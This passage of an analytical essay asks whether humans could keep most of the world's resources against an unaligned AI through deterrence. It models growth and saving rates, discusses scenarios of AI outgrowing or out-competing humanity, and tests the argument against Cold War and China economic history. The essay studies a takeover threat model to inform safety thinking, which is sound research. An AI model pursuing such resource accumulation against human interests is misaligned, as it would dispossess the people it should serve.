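A head start, by contrast, changes shares only until both sides are growing equally fast. If production doubles yearly, a side that begins two years late will have a quarter of the production it would otherwise have had, and that fraction won't shrink further. Humans who started with 99 units to 1 and lost two years would fall to about 96% of the total and stay there. They would have to be more than six years late to lose their majority through delay alone.

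These are estimates of what an automated economy could do if everybody tried. Grilo (2026), who reposted an interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip production would be the hardest thing to double every year, though he still thought fast growth likely. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and Binder replies that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. If the economists are right, the relevant dates are centuries away.

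He also thinks competition would push saving up, because companies and countries that own the machines would reinvest most of their output for fear of falling behind. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he discusses why competition makes low-growth restraint unstable. Higher saving would narrow the gap between humans and an unaligned AI, but it would leave less for the consumption that most people want wealth for. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* describes a version of this among households, in which each saves hard to secure a larger relative share of future wealth, so all of them consume less. A commenter objected that this prisoner's dilemma may depend on treating AI as a general rise in productivity, when it could equally be modelled as extra labour or capital.

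### Growth has to stop somewhere

A faster economy makes the slower saver's loss come sooner, but it doesn't change the eventual size of the loss, because nobody can grow forever.

Suppose the AI can multiply its holdings by a total factor $G$ before it runs out of things to grow into. This takes $\ln G / a$ years, during which humans multiply theirs by $G^{h/a}$. The ratio of human to AI holdings therefore changes by a factor of

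$$G^{\,h/a - 1}.$$

Only the proportion between the two growth rates appears here. Doubling both rates halves the time and leaves the final ratio alone.

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy hits the Earth, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose, then, that the AI's resources grow by a factor $G$ of a billion. If humans grow at half the AI's rate, the ratio of their resources to the AI's shrinks by a factor of about 32,000, and their share falls from 99% to 0.3%. If they reinvest 74% of their income, like the average economist's Ramsey planner, they end with a little under a third. They keep a majority only if they grow at more than about 78% of the AI's rate. But a side that grows 1% slower loses little, since a ratio of 99 to 1 becomes about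 81 to 1.

This model is crude because it ignores the possibility that one side's growth uses up the other's room to grow. But it suggests that deterrence could fix shares once both sides have run out of room. The growth gap would then be zero, and a threat that prevents attack would preserve the division at that point. Humans who wanted 99% of the resources would have to keep up during the earlier growth.

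### Patience and accurate beliefs

Saving is one peaceful way to gain share, and having more accurate beliefs may be another. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets move wealth toward traders with more accurate beliefs and eventually drive the rest out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied when this is true in complete markets, where people can buy a claim that pays out in any eventuality they specify. They found that whether a consumer survives in the long run depends entirely on her beliefs and her discount factor, which is the weight she gives to next year relative to this one. Alvaro Sandroni had found in 2000 that among equally patient traders in such markets, the survivors' beliefs must converge on the truth.

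The mechanism is easiest to see when consumers have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Then the ratio of two people's consumption after $t$ years is

$$\frac{c_1(t)}{c_2(t)} = \text{constant} \times \left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^{t} \times \frac{P_1}{P_2},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $P$ is the probability that each person gave in advance to the events that actually happened. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 loses ground to someone with 0.99 at about one percentage point a year, so a 99 to 1 lead lasts roughly 450 years. Now make them equally patient and let them trade once a year on the toss of a fair coin. If the richer one believes that heads has a 60% chance, she loses about two points a year on average, and her lead is gone in about 225 years. Moderate overconfidence is twice as expensive here as that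 much impatience.

This is partly good news for Christiano's purposes. In complete markets, how well a side does doesn't depend on what it wants the money for. A side that wants paperclips and a side that wants a flourishing civilisation do equally well if they are equally patient and equally well informed. An aligned AI that forecasts as well as its rival could make its owners equally well informed, provided that they act on its forecasts even when they disagree with them. It would be harder for the AI to make them equally patient, because how long they are willing to wait is part of what they want.

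There are other reasons to use the theorem with some care. Blume and Easley also found that learners do better in the market if their initial hypotheses include the truth. Among these learners, the ones with fewer unknowns to learn do better, so open-mindedness is a disadvantage, at least in the long run. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so a patient and accurate trader can still vanish. In incomplete markets the result may fail altogether, because survival can depend on other features of people's preferences, such as how they feel about risk. Real markets are very incomplete, particularly for anything like a contest between humans and AI, where nobody sells insurance against most of what could go wrong.

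Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to inequality among humans. They discuss Thomas Piketty's claim that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster than that of the poor, partly because the rich save more, but mainly because they earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future. In Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?* (2026), Trammell explains that full automation makes capital a substitute for labour, so a shortage of workers no longer limits the use of additional machines. In the extreme case that Trammell and Patel describe, the heirs of whoever invests in AI most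 patiently and shrewdly today end up with every galaxy.

Higher returns for larger fortunes are a different thing from patience. They help whoever is ahead, and in Christiano's scenario that is humans.

### When the larger side grows faster

Davidson's essay takes this idea to its limit. He starts from the observation that growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. But if AI can do all cognitive and physical work, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve,

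$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ sets the pace. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start at 0.6 and 0.4 of the total, with $k = 1$, then at $t = 1.5$ the first has $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ and the second has $0.4/(1-0.6) = 1$. The split has gone from 60 to 40 to about 86 to 14, although both sides used the same strategy, with the same saving rate and the same knowledge, and neither attacked. The formula goes to infinity for the larger side at $t = 1.67$, by which point it no longer describes a real economy. In practice growth would run into some physical limit, and the split would stay roughly where it was when both sides reached that limit. The longer growth accelerates, the more uneven the split becomes. Davidson thinks one country would become the vast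 majority of the world economy only if growth accelerated until output doubled every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

Increasing returns help humans in Christiano's scenario, but only if they pool their resources. A single human economy of 0.99 would lead an AI of 0.01 by 9,801 to 1 at $t = 1$. If the humans instead stay in 99 separate groups of 0.01, each grows exactly as fast as the AI, and the AI keeps its 1%. As in Taylor's theorem, the 99 groups don't need to cooperate to hold the AI to that share. Staying separate becomes dangerous when the AI is larger than any one human group. Suppose the AI has 40% and humans have three separate economies of 20% each. At $t = 2$ the AI has 2 units and each human economy has a third of a unit, so the AI's share has risen to two-thirds. If the three had combined, they would have had the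 60% in the 60 to 40 example, and their share would have grown.

Davidson goes through four objections. He calls the whole essay speculative, and he holds its conclusions lightly.

The first is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. If the US has 25% of world output and tries to grow alone, the countries with the other 75% can form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would put the US at around 70%. The US and its allies already have more than half.

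The second is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, are made in many steps spread across many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to recreate those steps. Davidson answers that a leader with more than half of world output might accept the damage. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and it would recover quickly if economies were doubling in weeks. It could also decouple gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

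Davidson takes the third objection, the diffusion of technology, much more seriously. The leader has to invent things that everyone else can copy, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the US for long periods. American companies with advanced AI would want to sell it abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would make its own country poorer in the short run and would have to make its companies comply. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion.

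The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 equals can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a government that can prevent its own citizens from splitting off, would probably overcome this worry. A human coalition against an unaligned AI would have this problem to some degree, but copies of a single AI with the same goals would not.

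### How quickly can the laggard copy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagreed with Davidson about diffusion, arguing that leaking, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's economy is moving a hundred times faster than normal, a new product will be obsolete by the time a rival has spent months or years buying it, taking it apart and working out how to make it. There would also be less to steal, because no human would know the important secrets once AI systems did the research.

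Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with extra clues and can use AI to work on them. But he was picturing a world in which most countries had access to good AI, while Kokotajlo was picturing one in which a single country had superhuman AI and the others had to wait. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might speed up almost a hundredfold if everyone had a comparable AI workforce. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a very rapid takeoff might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. He accepted that reverse engineering could well be too slow against such a lead.

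The remaining question was mostly about timing. If progress in AI levels off while the physical economy is still years from its limits, laggards get equally good AI and have time to catch up. They don't have that time if the leader owns more than half of the useful factories and machines within about six months. Davidson was less confident than Kokotajlo that physical capital could double that quickly. He also expected firms such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, to demand a large part of the profits in return for their help.

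Christiano assumes that humans have aligned AI about as capable as the unaligned kind, which puts them in the situation Davidson describes. If that holds, diffusion helps keep shares from diverging, but if the aligned systems are six months behind, diffusion may have little effect.

Kokotajlo also claimed that even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Davidson likewise set aside military intervention by other countries. Mutual deterrence prevents such attacks, which leaves embargoes and limits on growth as the ways to keep a small leader from outgrowing the rest.

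### Values that only want growth

Humans could in principle close a gap in saving by deciding to be more patient. But Carlsmith describes a rival with "locust-like" values, against which patience might not be enough. It wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

A paperclip maximiser wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, so it and humans could agree to expand a little more slowly and waste less. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn the whole thing to reach the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to sign an agreement against waste, because it likes waste. Carlsmith compares dealing with it to cooperating with a program that always defects, or with a leopard.

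The locust has two advantages in this example. It never stops to enjoy anything, so it reinvests everything. Humans could match that by putting off all consumption until growth ends, but few would want to, and until then they would live much as locusts do. The locust also grows faster by burning things that others want to keep, and humans can't match that without giving up what they wanted to win for. This second advantage may be small by itself. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a rival that grows 1% faster than humans over a billionfold expansion barely reduces humans' 99 to 1 lead. The advantage would matter much more if whoever arrived first kept everything.

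Carlsmith also thinks competition pushes toward locust-like values, since anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake gains an advantage. This applies within the human 99% as well. If some people save nearly everything and others spend, the savers eventually own most of what humans have. The human share may still look large while it passes to the people least inclined to use it. Patel has asked Trammell and the economist Alex Imas a similar question about what happens if some humans or AIs value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

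How much locusts could win depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier, in most respects, at perhaps 80%. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, and serious precautions would be needed mainly where defence is weak. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence is easier, which surprises him, though he's no expert on the physics. If they are wrong, humans would have to match the locusts' weapons, and locusts would be happy to go on building them.

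Some optimists also argue that everyone expanding through space soon reaches the maximum speed. That would shrink the advantage from burning galaxies, because burning more of them would no longer increase speed. Easy defence alone doesn't shrink that advantage. It lets humans keep the galaxies they have reached using few resources, which removes one drag on their growth, but a locust that can't take any of those galaxies can still expand everywhere else.

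## Did the Cold War division fix the superpowers' shares?

Between 1949 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and they never went to war with each other. Their armies faced each other across a line in Europe that neither crossed by force. If mutual deterrence fixes resource shares as well as preventing attack, we would expect to see fixed shares in this case.

### Percentages on half a sheet of paper

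The division began before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. On 9 October 1944, as the Red Army drove the Germans out of south-eastern Europe, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met in Moscow to settle who would have more influence there. According to the International Churchill Society's *Dividing the Balkans* (2015), Churchill wrote a list of percentages on a half-sheet of paper while the interpreter translated his remarks. Stalin ticked it with a blue pencil. CVCE's *The division of Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin (1944)* gives the figures.

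| Country | Soviet influence | British influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 10% | Soviet bloc |
| Greece | 10% | 90% | Western alliance |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% | Communist, but outside the Soviet bloc from 1948 |
| Hungary | 50% | 50% | Soviet bloc |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 25% | Soviet bloc |

Soviet historians first mentioned the story of the percentages agreement in 1958, and called it a lie. The British minutes, the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), contain no percentages. But they show Stalin agreeing that Britain should have the first say in Greece, and Churchill advising against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans.

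The minutes of the next day's meeting support Churchill's account. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944), the foreign ministers, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov, bargain over percentages, and Molotov says the idea came from the day before. He wanted 75% of Hungary because the Red Army was losing men there, and he would accept half of Yugoslavia if he got 90% of Bulgaria. When Eden suggested a three-member control commission for Bulgaria with a Soviet chairman, Molotov complained that this would give the Soviet Union 34%. Eden said he didn't care so much about the figures and only wanted Britain to be more than an observer. They settled on 80% for the Soviet Union in both Hungary and Bulgaria.

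Nobody ever explained what 20% of Hungary consisted of. Churchill came close to admitting this when commenting on the figures. Since Soviet armies were taking control of Hungary, he wrote, it was natural that "a major share of influence should rest with them" (quoted in Bideleux and Jeffries's history of Eastern Europe).

The deal held in Greece. When British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens that December, Stalin didn't interfere, and the Greek communists went on to lose a civil war. In 1956 Churchill said that Stalin had never broken his word to him. But in Hungary, the West had lost its one-fifth share by the end of the 1940s. Yugoslavia ended up between the two blocs, but only because its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, had his own army and quarrelled with Stalin in 1948.

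The fractions didn't last, but the line between the two sides' clients did. This fits the earlier account, in which a threat needs an obvious act that a rival can forbid in advance. An army crossing into Greece is such an act. A drop in British influence in Budapest from 20% to 15% isn't, and nobody would have fought over it. The armies drew this line in 1944 and 1945, before nuclear deterrence existed, so at most deterrence kept it where it was.

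### The line in Europe

Eisenhower's 1952 campaign platform called for "rollback" of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. But American presidents privately agreed that they couldn't change the status of Moscow's allies, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Truman had tried to destabilise the Soviet bloc, mainly by covert means, after the 1948 communist coup in Czechoslovakia, but repeated disasters made him stop.

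In 1956 Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution, and Eisenhower did not intervene. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the liberal reforms known as the Prague Spring, and Lyndon Johnson did not intervene either. The RealClearWorld commentary *Since When Does America Oppose Spheres of Influence?* (2022) describes both decisions as tacit admissions that the eastern side of Europe's Cold War divide belonged to the Kremlin.

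Nearly three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the easiest way out was through West Berlin. The East was losing resources to the West although no troops had moved, and a threat of retaliation could not stop the loss. In 1961 the East German government instead built a wall on its own side of the dividing line. The Western powers protested but left it standing.

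The fourth episode was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including both superpowers, declared Europe's frontiers inviolable. The Soviet government had wanted this for years. West Germany insisted on a sentence allowing states to change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement, and in 1990 East and West Germany united in this way. So the document that came closest to making the division permanent ruled out only changes made by force.

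### Unwritten rules

Neither superpower admitted to having such an arrangement. Paul Keal explains why in *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983). A sphere of influence is a region where a power's rivals accept its control. Such a sphere contradicts the principle that all states are equally sovereign, so the United States couldn't endorse it. The Soviet Union claimed to act for socialism, so it couldn't openly treat socialist countries as its property.

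Observers inferred the understanding from conduct. The United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, and the Soviet Union sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Each government justified its actions with a doctrine claiming special rights in its own region, and each tolerated the other's intervention. The inference depended on continued compliance, and Keal was cautious about it. He wrote that it had looked fairly safe a decade earlier, but by 1983 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the two powers were at odds over martial law in Poland. In a chapter of his book, *International Order and Spheres of Influence* (1983), he also distinguishes order between the two powers from order inside each sphere, and asks whether spheres that have kept the peace so far might lead to disorder later.

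The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the whole period the "long peace". A review of his book, Opinion Archives' *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, describes his view that the superpowers had gradually evolved rules for their rivalry. He listed five:

- respect each other's spheres of influence;
- avoid direct military confrontation;
- use nuclear weapons only as a last resort;
- prefer a predictable anomaly, such as a divided Berlin, to an unpredictable attempt to tidy it up;
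- don't try to undermine the other side's leaders.

Four of the five concern violence or crises and the fifth concerns leaders. There is no rule about who may grow richer.

Gaddis gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the peace, but not all of it. An essay on E-International Relations quotes him as saying that they forced leaders to face "the reality of what war is really like". The essay gives perhaps equal weight to another part of his explanation, that each side tacitly accepted being watched by the other's satellites. He also thought it helped that there were only two superpowers and that their economies had little to do with each other. He thought a good deal of the peace was accidental. In a passage that History News Network quotes, he says that the postwar nations "lucked into" a system that served order, if not justice, better than one might have expected.

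Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, doesn't think that spheres of influence were enough for a stable peace. According to Hoopla, a digital library service, his book *A Constructed Peace* (1999) argues that even if both sides had accepted the division of Europe, they still had Germany to fight about, and above all whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. A stable peace took shape only when the powers had resolved that. On Trachtenberg's account this happened around 1963, when West Germany stayed non-nuclear, American troops stayed there, and the Soviet Union stopped pressing the Western powers over Berlin. The Clements Center, a history institute in Texas, stresses the book's discussion of how deeply nuclear weapons affected relations between the powers. In the book, these weapons are a source of danger as well as caution, since the prospect of a German bomb was much of what alarmed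 Moscow.

I think Trachtenberg's argument is the most important of the three for Christiano's purposes. If he is right, the threat of retaliation wasn't enough to stabilise even the territorial division, which also required a bargain about how strong one of the parties could become.

### Two growth rates

While the dividing line stayed in place, the two superpowers' economies grew at different speeds. The best-known long-run estimates of output, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, adjust for price differences between countries. The Maddison Project has continued and revised his work since his death.

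| Year | Soviet output as a share of American | Soviet share of world output | American share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 35% | 10% | 27% |
| 1973 | 43% | 9% | 22% |
| 1990 | 34% | 7% | 21% |

From 1950 to 1973 the Soviet economy grew by a little under 5% a year and the American by a little under 4%. At those rates, the Soviet Union would have caught up in roughly another century. In its 1961 programme, though, the Communist Party promised to overtake American output per head by 1970, and in the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, the best-selling one in America, Paul Samuelson showed the Soviet economy passing the American one as early as 1984. But from 1973 to 1990 the Soviet economy grew by about 1.6% a year and the American by about 3%.

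On these figures, Soviet output relative to America's rose by eight points after 1950 and then fell by nine, so it was about the same at the end of the Cold War as at the start of that period. Deterrence did not prevent either change. The Soviet share of world output did not rise even when the Soviet economy was growing faster than America's, because Japan, West Germany and others were growing faster still.

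The CIA's estimates were higher. Allen Dulles, its director, said in 1958 that Soviet output had risen from about a third of American output in 1950 to about 40% in 1956. The agency's later estimates peaked at nearly 60% in the 1970s and were still around half at the end of the 1980s. Critics thought these figures far too high, because Soviet prices were a poor guide to what buyers would pay, many goods were shoddy, and officials exaggerated output. The Soviet economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin claimed in 1987 that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, while official statistics showed about ninetyfold growth. Some Soviet economists put their country's output at less than a third of America's by the end of the Soviet period.

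The disagreement also has a technical cause. A country tends to make a lot of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger when valued at the other country's prices. Soviet output looks much larger in dollar prices than in rouble prices. The CIA averaged the two, which is reasonable, though there is no single correct way to average them.

This dispute matters most for the defence burden, because the same military spending takes up a larger share of a smaller economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, from 6–8% of output to 11–13%, after concluding that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15–17%, against about 6% for the United States. If the Soviet economy was a third the size of the American one rather than half, spending estimated at 15% of output would be more than 22%.

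Deterrence cost the poorer side more than twice as large a fraction of its income as it cost the richer side, though most of that money went to conventional forces rather than nuclear weapons.

### Competing without fighting

Some Americans set out to use this difference. In 1972, the year of the first treaty limiting each side's missile forces, Andrew Marshall wrote a paper for the research organisation RAND called *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. He proposed treating the arms race as a decades-long contest between two sides with limited budgets. He argued that the United States should look for areas where it had a lasting advantage and the Soviet Union would find it expensive to keep up. To find them, it had to study how Soviet ministries and armed services made decisions, since they often built what they had always built instead of what an ideal strategist would have chosen.

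Marshall went on to run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. The standard example of his approach is the bomber. The Soviet Union had the longest borders in the world and a long-standing fear of air attack, so an American bomber that could fly under its radar gave it a reason to spend heavily on air defences along its entire border. That money could not then go to factories or to weapons that could threaten the United States. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon officially adopted the idea under the name "competitive strategies".

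Such a strategy is meant to change the rival's growth rate, not to win a war or even gain territory, and it leaves the rival's arsenal intact.

The other instrument was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from communist countries. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods and technology, and any member could block an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty and relied on each government to police its own firms.

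The Western allies didn't always manage to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it milling machines and computer controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The allies also disagreed about which exports were dangerous. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave way within months. Soviet intelligence also ran a large programme to acquire Western technology, which came to light when the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov passed thousands of documents to the French.

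The effect of the controls is hard to measure. The Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360 family of computers but produced its version several years after the original, when IBM already had a newer generation. This resembles the situation Kokotajlo described, in which the copier is always a generation behind, although Soviet computing might have lagged even without CoCom. Through CoCom, governments tried for 45 years to hold back a nuclear rival's economy, and the rival never treated this as a reason for war.

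In the 1950s CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. By 1985, when China also had nuclear weapons, they had reversed this and were approving sales to China that they would have refused to the Soviet Union.

### Why the Soviet share fell

Historians and economists disagree about why the Soviet economy stagnated and why the state then broke up. Their explanations overlap but have different implications for whether deterrence could have kept the superpowers' shares steady.

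The simplest explanation for the fall in the Soviet share is internal decay. In a 1995 paper, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer compared Soviet growth with that of other countries and found that, after accounting for investment and education, it was the worst in the world from 1960 to 1989. Soviet planners kept adding machines, but each addition produced less because machines were a poor substitute for workers in Soviet industry. This complicates the previous section's lesson about saving, since the Soviet Union invested a much larger fraction of its output than the United States did and still fell behind. Growth depends on the saving rate multiplied by the return. If internal decay was the main cause, the Soviet share fell because of how the Soviet Union ran itself, and no threat could have protected it.

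Another explanation is the fall in oil prices. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet collapse, argued that oil and gas exports had hidden the weakness of the Soviet economy, especially by paying for imported grain. Oil prices rose to about $35 a barrel around 1980 and fell below $15 in 1986 after Saudi Arabia increased production. On this view, a country's share can drop sharply when the world price of its exports falls. The Soviet government did not threaten nuclear war over the price of oil, and could not plausibly have done so.

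The Soviet Union also paid to maintain its empire. It sold its East European allies energy at below world prices and took overpriced manufactured goods in return. It also supported clients further away and fought a war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. If this was a serious drain, the Cold War division slowed Soviet growth, because deterrence helped the Soviet Union keep a sphere of influence that was making it poorer.

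The explanation that gives most credit to the West is that American pressure reduced the Soviet share, through the arms build-up, export controls and support for anti-Soviet forces abroad. This would be direct evidence that one nuclear power can deliberately reduce another's share without attacking it. But the evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. By the CIA's own estimates, growth in Soviet defence spending slowed in the mid-1970s and didn't pick up much in the 1980s, as we'd expect it to have done if Reagan's build-up had forced the Soviet Union into a spending race. Easterly and Fischer found only tentative evidence that the defence burden contributed to the slowdown in Soviet economic growth. Soviet leaders may still have changed course because they expected to lose a future race in technology.

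The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth combined several of these in a 2000 article, *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. Against scholars who thought that new ideas, especially Mikhail Gorbachev's, had ended the Cold War, they argued that relative decline had made the old policy too expensive. They also added a cause that others had neglected. Western firms had begun to spread research and production across many countries, and the Soviet bloc was shut out of this. It was competing with a network of companies in all the richest countries, not just with American industry, and being outside that network was a growing disadvantage. This resembles Davidson's point that the real contest is between trading blocs. It also means that the Soviet Union's position got worse partly because of what other countries did with each other for ordinary commercial reasons.

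None of these accounts needs a war, and it is hard to think of one that would make deterrence the thing that failed.

### What the arsenal protected

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it had around 30,000 nuclear warheads, about 10,000 of them on long-range weapons that could reach the United States. The total had peaked at about 40,000 in 1986. Nobody had invaded the country, and no government thought an invasion would be safe.

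Even so, the Soviet Union lost holdings as well as share. Russia, which inherited the arsenal, had about three-quarters of Soviet territory and half the population after the other fourteen republics left. In Maddison's figures, Russia's output was about 20% of America's in 1990, compared with 34% for the whole Soviet Union, so the break-up alone removed two-fifths of the total. After the economic depression of the 1990s, Russia's output was down to about 9% of America's in 1998. Moscow had also lost its sphere of influence in Eastern Europe, most of which had joined NATO, the Western alliance, by 2004.

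The previous section's arithmetic covers growth, but this loss was of a different kind. A deterrent is aimed at other states, so it would have been no use against Lithuanians who wanted independence, or against a Russian leadership that preferred to run Russia without a Soviet Union above it.

Nuclear weapons may even have made the retreat easier. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argued in the early 1990s that a secure deterrent had made the world less threatening for Soviet leaders, who could therefore risk reforming and giving up territory. Stalin had wanted Eastern Europe as a buffer against another invasion. Gorbachev had thousands of missiles and needed a buffer much less, so in 1989 he let the East European governments fall. This argument follows from the theory of the nuclear revolution. If it is right, deterrence makes resource shares easier to change.

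In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998), Gaddis argues that nuclear weapons stabilised the Cold War but probably also prolonged it. This is his explanation for why it didn't end in the early 1960s, when it was already clear that capitalism had revived, command economies showed no sign of matching it, and the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China and been humiliated over Cuba. In his 1997 book *We Now Know*, he also argues that the weapons preserved the image of a formidable Soviet Union long after its decline had begun.

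A large arsenal can preserve a country's standing for a while after its economy no longer justifies it. If so, influence doesn't track output closely in the short run, and a country that judges its rival's strength by weapons may be slow to notice that shares have moved. But the delay lasted about thirty years at most. After 1998 the reverse happened, as Russia's economy nearly doubled in a decade, helped by higher oil prices, while its arsenal kept shrinking.

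### China since 1990

China's rise is a clearer case than the Soviet decline because no state collapsed. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and had a few hundred warheads in 1990, when the United States had more than 20,000. At market exchange rates, China's output was about 6% of America's in 1990. It reached about three-quarters in 2021, then fell to just under two-thirds in 2024, mainly because of a weak property market, a weaker currency and higher American inflation. The growth gap averaged about seven percentage points a year over those 34 years.

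Whose share fell depends on how we measure. At market exchange rates, the United States had about 26% of world output in both 1990 and 2024. China's gain corresponds mostly to losses elsewhere, above all in Japan, whose share fell from about 14% to under 4%. If we adjust for lower prices in China, the American share fell from about a fifth to about 15%, and China's rose from about 4% to 19%. The adjusted figures better reflect what a country can build at home, such as ships and factories, while market rates better reflect what it can buy abroad. China's share of world manufacturing output rose even more, from about 3% to nearly 30%.

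Americans became richer throughout, as their economy more than doubled after inflation. A good part of China's growth came from trade with the United States. American holdings therefore grew while, by at least one reasonable measure, the American share shrank. Deterrence held the whole time and had no bearing on this outcome.

Deterrence may have affected the superpowers' shares indirectly, because it protects a rising state during the period when others have most reason to stop it. Before nuclear weapons, a leading power that saw a rival catching up could attack while it was still ahead. The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. His choice of cases is open to dispute. But the American government did discuss attacking China's nuclear facilities in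 1963 and 1964, before the first Chinese test, and decided against it. Once China could retaliate, such an attack became far more dangerous.

The United States eventually responded in another way, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022, a measure similar to CoCom's export controls.

### How far the comparison goes

There are very few cases. India and Pakistan are a third, smaller one. India's economy was roughly six times the size of Pakistan's when both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it is now about ten times the size. Their peace was less complete, since they fought at Kargil in 1999. We also can't know whether shares would have moved more or less during the Cold War without nuclear weapons. Perhaps the Soviet Union would have lost a war in 1962, or won one. And we know about these cases only because deterrence lasted long enough for growth to matter.

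A few cases are enough to show that shares can move a long way between nuclear powers at peace. They are much weaker evidence of how fast shares can move. Every economy in these examples depended on human workers, who take twenty years to raise and train, and a growth gap of seven points sustained for three decades was about the largest between major powers. Binder's estimates for an automated economy allow gaps several times larger.

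States also differ from AI systems in ways that can affect who ends up ahead. The Soviet Union fell apart partly because its republics wanted different things, whereas copies of a single AI would share their goals. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Soviet leaders also cared how their citizens lived, and some eventually preferred a smaller, more normal country to an empire.

The Soviet Union began the Cold War with about a third of American output, and the larger economy won. That outcome does not show that the larger side usually wins, since China began with a sixteenth of American output and closed most of the gap.

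## Who gets what neither side yet holds?

During the Cold War, dozens of countries belonged to neither bloc. They were the period's closest equivalent to unclaimed resources, because a superpower could win one over without taking anything its rival held. The superpowers competed for these countries largely through proxy conflict, backing rival local parties while avoiding direct combat with each other, and the line between the blocs in Europe did not move.

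### Egypt, Angola and Afghanistan

Egypt moved from the Soviet side to the American side in the 1970s. The Soviet Union had armed it since 1955 and helped build the Aswan High Dam, and by 1970 Soviet crews were running Egyptian air defences against Israel. In 1972 President Anwar Sadat sent most Soviet military personnel home. He fought Israel in 1973 with Soviet weapons, then turned to Washington, cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with Moscow in 1976 and made peace with Israel in 1979. The Soviet Union lost the use of Egyptian ports and airfields, and Sadat stopped repaying several billion dollars that Egypt owed it, mostly for weapons. The United States gained an ally, to which it has given more than a billion dollars of military aid in most years since.

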